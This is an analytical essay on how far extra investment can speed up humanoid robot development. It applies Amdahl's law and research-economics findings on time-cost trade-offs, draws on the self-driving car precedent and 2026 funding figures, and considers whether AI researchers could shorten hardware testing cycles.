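More money can speed up data recording and most trials, because this work can be divided almost perfectly among teams working at the same time. Developing a new robot hand involves steps that must happen in order. Engineers design it, suppliers make the parts, technicians assemble it and test it for wear, and researchers train a model on it and see which objects it drops. Until they have done all this, they don't know whether the next version needs stronger fingers, better touch sensors or just more data.

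Suppose a household robot makes 2,000 grasps a day and its hand should last three years, or about 2.2 million grasps. A test rig that closes the hand every two seconds, day and night, would take 51 days to complete them. With a hundred rigs, engineers would learn much more about how often hands break, but they would still wait 51 days. They can shorten the test by making the hand grip harder or faster, but then a part may fail from heat or overload that would never occur in a kitchen.

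Figure's recent work includes both kinds of step. Between August and October 2026, video coming into its Index app rose from 30 to 81 minutes a second. That October, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, told staff that the company had finalised the design of its next humanoid, Figure 04, and that parts were arriving, according to 科创板日报's *Figure大会透露未来路线* (2026) ("Figure's staff meeting reveals its plans"). New motors, batteries and hands were going through reliability tests, and the hands had been among the hardest parts to develop. Figure had unveiled the previous humanoid a year earlier. It had set new specifications for that robot's moving parts to suit its Helix model, and it could learn what Helix required of the hardware only by running it on older robots.

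Buying computing can also involve a wait. Figure signed a deal for an initial $3.5 billion of computing in September 2026 but expects the first chips in the second half of 2027, 10 to 16 months after the announcement, according to The Rundown's *Figure bets on up to 100,000 GPUs to scale its humanoid AI*.

Some evidence of reliability also takes months or years to collect. In *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Andrei Danescu, who runs the warehouse-robot company Dexory, says that a demo is easy and the real test is a robot that has worked at a hundred sites for a year or two. Investors can pay for the hundred sites, but they can't shorten the year or two of operation. Danescu has a reason to stress this test, since his company sells robots that have passed it, but a one-month trial can't reveal parts that loosen after 14 months.

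Steps that seem to depend on each other can sometimes overlap. Figure can film people making beds before its robot hand is finished, and Generalist's recordings from pincers worn by people remain useful when it changes robots. The risk is that a new hand will have touch sensors and the old recordings will contain no touch data.

### The speed-up formula

If a company can do a share p of the work k times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole programme speeds up by a factor of

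1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to estimate how much a program gains from extra processors. The same calculation applies to a ten-year robotics programme that spends eight years on recording, training and trials, and two on steps that must be done in sequence. If ten times the money makes the first part ten times faster, that part takes 0.8 years and the whole programme takes 2.8, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even unlimited money could not make the programme more than five times as fast, because the two years of sequential steps would remain.

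The 0.8 is an assumption, since nobody has measured p for robotics. The next table keeps the two years of waiting and changes the amount of work that money can speed up.

| Work that money can speed up | p | Total now | Total with k = 10 | Speed-up | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.2 | 2.5 years | 2.05 years | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 4 years | 2.2 years | 1.8 | 2 |
| 8 years | 0.8 | 10 years | 2.8 years | 3.6 | 5 |
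| 18 years | 0.9 | 20 years | 3.8 years | 5.3 | 10 |
| 198 years | 0.99 | 200 years | 21.8 years | 9.2 | 100 |

People who think robots need an enormous amount of data tend to be sceptical about money, but their view implies a high p, so money should make a large difference to the date, though the date would still be distant. Someone who thinks the recordings are nearly sufficient should expect reliable robots soon and expect extra money to do little. Goldberg's 100,000 years is therefore a better reason to say that even heavy spending may leave a long wait than to say that spending is useless.

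The waiting time is just as uncertain. If the programme needed four years of waiting instead of two, with the same eight years of other work, ten times the money would speed it up only 2.5 times. Overlap makes only a modest difference. If the original two years of waiting all happened during the other work, the programme would take eight years with the current budget and two with the larger one, a speed-up of four.

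The formula also generously assumes that a company with k times the budget can collect data k times as fast. A company that hires a hundred thousand recorders in a month will probably pay more for each, and get worse footage, than one that hires them over two years. And k measures only how fast the company reaches a fixed amount of data, while additional data brings less improvement as the dataset grows.

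### The price of haste

Economists have studied hurried research since the 1960s, mostly with military and industrial projects in mind. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, considered a problem with many possible solutions, each unlikely to work. Edison reportedly tested 1,600 materials for his light bulb filament. He could have tested them one at a time and stopped at the first success, or paid to test all 1,600 at once and wasted most of the money.

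Scherer's example has ten approaches, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A company that runs them all at once reaches that 89% after one period, while a company that tries them in turn may need ten periods but can stop as soon as an approach works. This comparison extends his example to average times and costs, with each approach costing one unit.

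| Schedule | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at once | 1 period | 10 |
| Two batches of five | 1.3 periods | 6.6 |
| One at a time | 4.5 periods | 4.5 |

Spending ten times as much per period finishes the project 4.5 times sooner on average, but costs 2.2 times as much in total. Using two batches gives most of the speed for two-thirds of that cost. The extra cost rises with how certain a company wants to be of success. Scherer calculated that finishing in one period instead of 25 costs about twice as much for an 80% chance of success, and about 4.3 times as much for a 99% chance.

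These figures apply if a company learns nothing from a failed approach. If each failed hand instead raises the next one's chance of success by ten percentage points, from 20% to 30% and so on, the patient company needs only three periods on average and is almost certain to succeed eventually. The hurried company learns nothing until all ten hands are finished, so it still has an 11% chance that none will work. Its speed advantage falls from a factor of 4.5 to about three.

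Running several approaches at once also lets teams exchange ideas, and if more than one approach succeeds, the company can keep the best. Scherer thought, though, that projects within one organisation tend to follow whatever its leaders favour, so ten robot hands from ten rival companies are likely to differ more than ten from one company. Scherer also showed that the larger the reward for success, the more approaches are worth running at once. Investors who expect robots to do a large share of the world's manual work can therefore reasonably accept a lot of waste.

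Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) estimated the trade-off between time and cost for 29 new products and analysed its elasticity, the percentage by which cost rises when a company cuts the schedule by 1%. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* reports similar estimates for 20 factories that companies built abroad using American technology. It found that haste was more expensive in large projects and where nobody had sold the technology before. Humanoid hands are new in this sense, and some companies' plans for them are large.

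If the elasticity were 2 at every schedule, ten times the total spending would cut the time to about a third. With an elasticity of 1, it would cut the time to a tenth, as the optimists say. Both values are illustrations, and no one has published an estimate for robots.

In *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, Dierickx and Cool (1989) offer an explanation for why haste is inefficient. They compare a company's know-how to water in a bathtub. The company can open the tap further at any moment, but the level takes time to rise, and some water leaks away as knowledge goes out of date. Spending twice as much for half the time adds less know-how than steady spending would, just as MBA students may not learn two years' material in one year even if they get twice the teaching. They cite work by Scherer and Mansfield as evidence that this happens in practice, and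 conclude that crash research programmes are usually less effective.

Dierickx and Cool also point out that one kind of asset may depend on another. A company without a service network hears fewer complaints and suggestions, so it has more trouble improving its products. A robot company with no customers has the same problem, however large its laboratory. But Dierickx and Cool don't think this is true of every asset, and it mostly isn't true of recordings.

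Research teams can also duplicate each other's work, which Jones and Williams (1999) call "stepping on toes" in *Too Much of a Good Thing?* In their growth model, the flow of new designs is proportional to R^λ, where R is the amount of research and λ is at most 1. If λ is 1, ten times the research produces ten times as many designs. If λ is lower, the increase is smaller because some of the extra effort repeats what others are doing, either by accident or because companies are racing for the same patent. A dozen humanoid companies each developing their own hand in secret are an example.

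Sequeira and Neves (2020) combined published estimates of this exponent in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* and found an average of about 0.2. At that value, ten times the research produces only 1.6 times as much new knowledge per year, and doubling the new knowledge per year takes 32 times the research. According to *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), the result suggests that researchers can't easily work in parallel.

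This is the best empirical evidence for the pessimists, but the estimates come from studies of knowledge production in general, not of engineers working towards a known goal. Sequeira and Neves also found some publication bias, and higher values in studies that measured effort by the number of researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that λ is hard to separate from the tendency of discoveries to get harder as a field advances. An exponent of 0.2 may therefore reflect this growing difficulty as well as duplicated work.

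Applying the exponent of 0.2 to recording makes little sense, because recording involves no discovery. If the exponent is applied only to the two years of waiting in the ten-year example, ten times the money shortens the wait to about 15 months and the whole programme to a little over two years, a speed-up of 4.9. If it is applied to the whole programme, the speed-up is 1.6. The disagreement over money is largely about which of these treatments is closer to the truth.

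### What self-driving cars suggest

Self-driving cars are the closest precedent for a rich industry trying to speed up the development of machines that must work in unpredictable surroundings. Google began its project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use such cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of the project, began offering the public rides with no one at the wheel in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. That was three years later than Brin had predicted, and for years afterwards most Americans couldn't get such a ride.

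Some well-funded rivals never reached that point or couldn't sustain it. Argo AI closed in 2022 although Ford and Volkswagen had invested billions of dollars in it. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was carrying paying passengers in San Francisco by 2022. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and California suspended its driverless permits. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

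Waymo survived partly because its owner could bear the losses for longer. Investors now value it at $126 billion, but the Alphabet division that includes it lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million (Hong 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). The division also contains other businesses, so not all of the loss is Waymo's. Money was evidently necessary, since nobody has built a large driverless service cheaply, but it wasn't sufficient. Even with $10 billion, Cruise couldn't skip the years of careful testing that might have prevented its accident.

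Waymo expanded much faster once its cars worked. It took eleven years to reach the public in one area and less than six more to reach the 14 cities reported in September in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In October it added nearly 250 square miles in five cities within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In California alone, it was giving about 357,000 rides a week in September, 50% more than a year earlier. More money can speed up this stage considerably because a company can prepare several cities at once.

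Even so, Waymo has expanded in steps. It began admitting people from its waiting lists in San Diego and Tampa in early September, and *From the road* (Waymo, 2026) announced on 14 October that anyone there could ride. California's regulator had to approve larger service areas before Waymo could use them. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) adds that Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in the summer. A problem with the shared software can hold back every car, however many the company has bought.

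The figures Hubbard collected also show how unevenly a large fleet improves. Waymo's cars drove 18% more in California in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while reported collisions fell from 291 to 201. But remote staff helped the cars 4.9 times per thousand miles in both quarters. One quarter is too short to show a trend, but if the rate stays flat, the cost of help will grow with the fleet. Robot companies face the same problem when their robots need people to step in.

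Some of the eleven years before Phoenix was time that money couldn't shorten, but perhaps not all of it. Google's early project was small, the neural networks of 2009 were poor, and a bigger budget might have brought better sensors sooner. We can't tell what p was, because we can't rerun those years with more money.

Manipulation is harder than driving in two respects. Waymo could add sensors, computers and software to cars whose wheels, brakes and steering already worked well, while humanoid companies are still redesigning the hand. A household robot also has to fold, wipe, pour and carry, whereas driving is one job with one set of rules.

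In other respects, handling objects should be easier to automate than driving. A driverless taxi is of little use until it can handle almost everything on its route, but a robot that only folds napkins can earn money. The amount of testing needed to prove safety differs even more. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower death rate, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death. That would take almost two years at the rate Waymo drove in California in the third quarter, when it covered 33.3 million miles. A towel-folding robot can demonstrate a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in 100 robot-hours. The years spent on road testing are therefore a poor guide for robots that handle soft, light objects, but a better one for robots whose mistakes could injure someone, such as a robot carrying boiling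 water past a toddler.

### Where the investment goes

Funding has grown quickly enough to test the optimists' claim. Robotics companies raised about $27.6 billion in venture capital in 2025, twice the $13.7 billion raised in 2024, according to *Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* (Javaheri, 2026). Humanoid companies alone had raised nearly $12 billion in 2026 by the end of November, more than double the record set in 2025, according to Dealroom data cited by Lichtenberg. Chinese robotics companies raised over 46 billion yuan (about $6.7 billion) across 288 rounds in the first half of 2026, and 49 of them raised money at least twice in that period, Yicai reports. These totals overlap, so they can't be added together.

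Much robotics investment is unrelated to handling objects. The largest share in 2025, $8 billion, went to defence and security, including $6.2 billion for drones and similar aircraft. Industrial robots received $5.9 billion, consumer robots $5.3 billion, and robot software and AI $3.4 billion, including $600 million for Physical Intelligence. Companies that make components, such as sensors, received only $1.5 billion. If slow progress in hands and touch sensing is delaying the rest of the field, investors are putting relatively little into solving that problem, although humanoid companies also develop their own hands.

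A good part of the money spent on humanoid robots goes to recordings. Figure was spending $8.1 million a week on data in October. Oana Jinga, a co-founder of Dexory, said the humanoid builders she had met were all setting up "robot gyms" and giving people goggles and gloves to record their movements. Under the speed-up formula, this makes sense at first because recording is the easiest work to divide. In the ten-year example, though, a tenfold budget raises the waiting steps' share of the total time from 20% to 71%. At that point, spending another dollar on a faster machine shop may save more time than spending it on video.

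Investors could also stop paying. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and the PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The drop hadn't cut off humanoid funding by then, since the year's total includes those months. But private funding rounds take months to arrange, so investors probably agreed to many of the deals in that total before shares fell.

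Robot companies would be badly exposed if investment fell. In 2025, robotics investors got back only $156.6 million from acquisitions and stock-market listings, less than 1% of what they put in that year. Most robot companies don't earn enough to pay for their own research, so they depend on raising more money from investors. A prolonged fall in investment might also make chips and engineers cheaper, but that would help only the companies that still had cash.

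Cutting a budget delays progress more than an equal increase speeds it up. In the ten-year example, halving the budget adds eight years, while doubling it saves four. Stopping and restarting would probably be worse, because a team that breaks up loses know-how, like the water leaking from Dierickx and Cool's bathtub. Investors who want robots soon might therefore get them sooner by guaranteeing a moderate budget for ten years than by providing an enormous one for two.

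### Whether AI researchers could shorten the wait

The steps that require waiting also involve a good deal of thinking, which AI systems might do much faster than people. They can already write control programs, build simulated objects and run robotics experiments in simulation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how this might spread to physical research. AI systems would first direct people to run more experiments, often in parallel, and robots would later take over the experiments.

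Suppose the two years of waiting in the example consist of two rounds of hardware development. In each round, engineers spend four months on analysis and design, and eight months pass while suppliers make parts and technicians build and wear-test the hand. With ten times the money, the programme takes about 34 months. If AI cut analysis and design to a few days per round, the programme would take about 26 months. Needing fewer rounds would save more time. If AI also designed the hand well enough to need only one round, the programme would take about 18 months, a speed-up of almost seven times over the original ten years.

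Engineers can skip a round only if they can accurately predict how the hand will behave. Simulators are weakest on soft materials and close contact, where a new hand most needs testing. AI may therefore save more time on motors and gearboxes than on fingertips. It could also learn more from each test, for instance by examining every drop in a month of trials instead of the few an engineer has time to watch.

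Adding more AI researchers would help less. If λ is 0.2, a thousand times the research effort produces new knowledge only four times as fast. Copies of one model might duplicate each other's ideas even more than people do, because they think alike. But they might also coordinate better, since they can share every result at once and wouldn't race each other for patents. The estimates of λ are all based on human researchers, so we can't tell from them which effect would be stronger.

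Robots that cannot yet handle everyday objects reliably can still help run the experiments meant to improve them, because people can arrange the laboratory to suit them. A fixed arm can close a test hand two million times or put a mug back on its mark, and in *WorldAug* one robot already rearranged the scene for another. Such machines would save labour and keep the trials going overnight, but each grasp would still take as long as before.

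AI could shorten the wait most by making better hardware unnecessary. RoboDojo's expert operators completed even the precise tasks with today's grippers, so developers who want a robot to do that kind of work could keep those grippers and improve the software, where money and AI researchers are most useful. Developers who want a robot to find keys in a bag by touch would still have to build a better hand and test it until it wears out.
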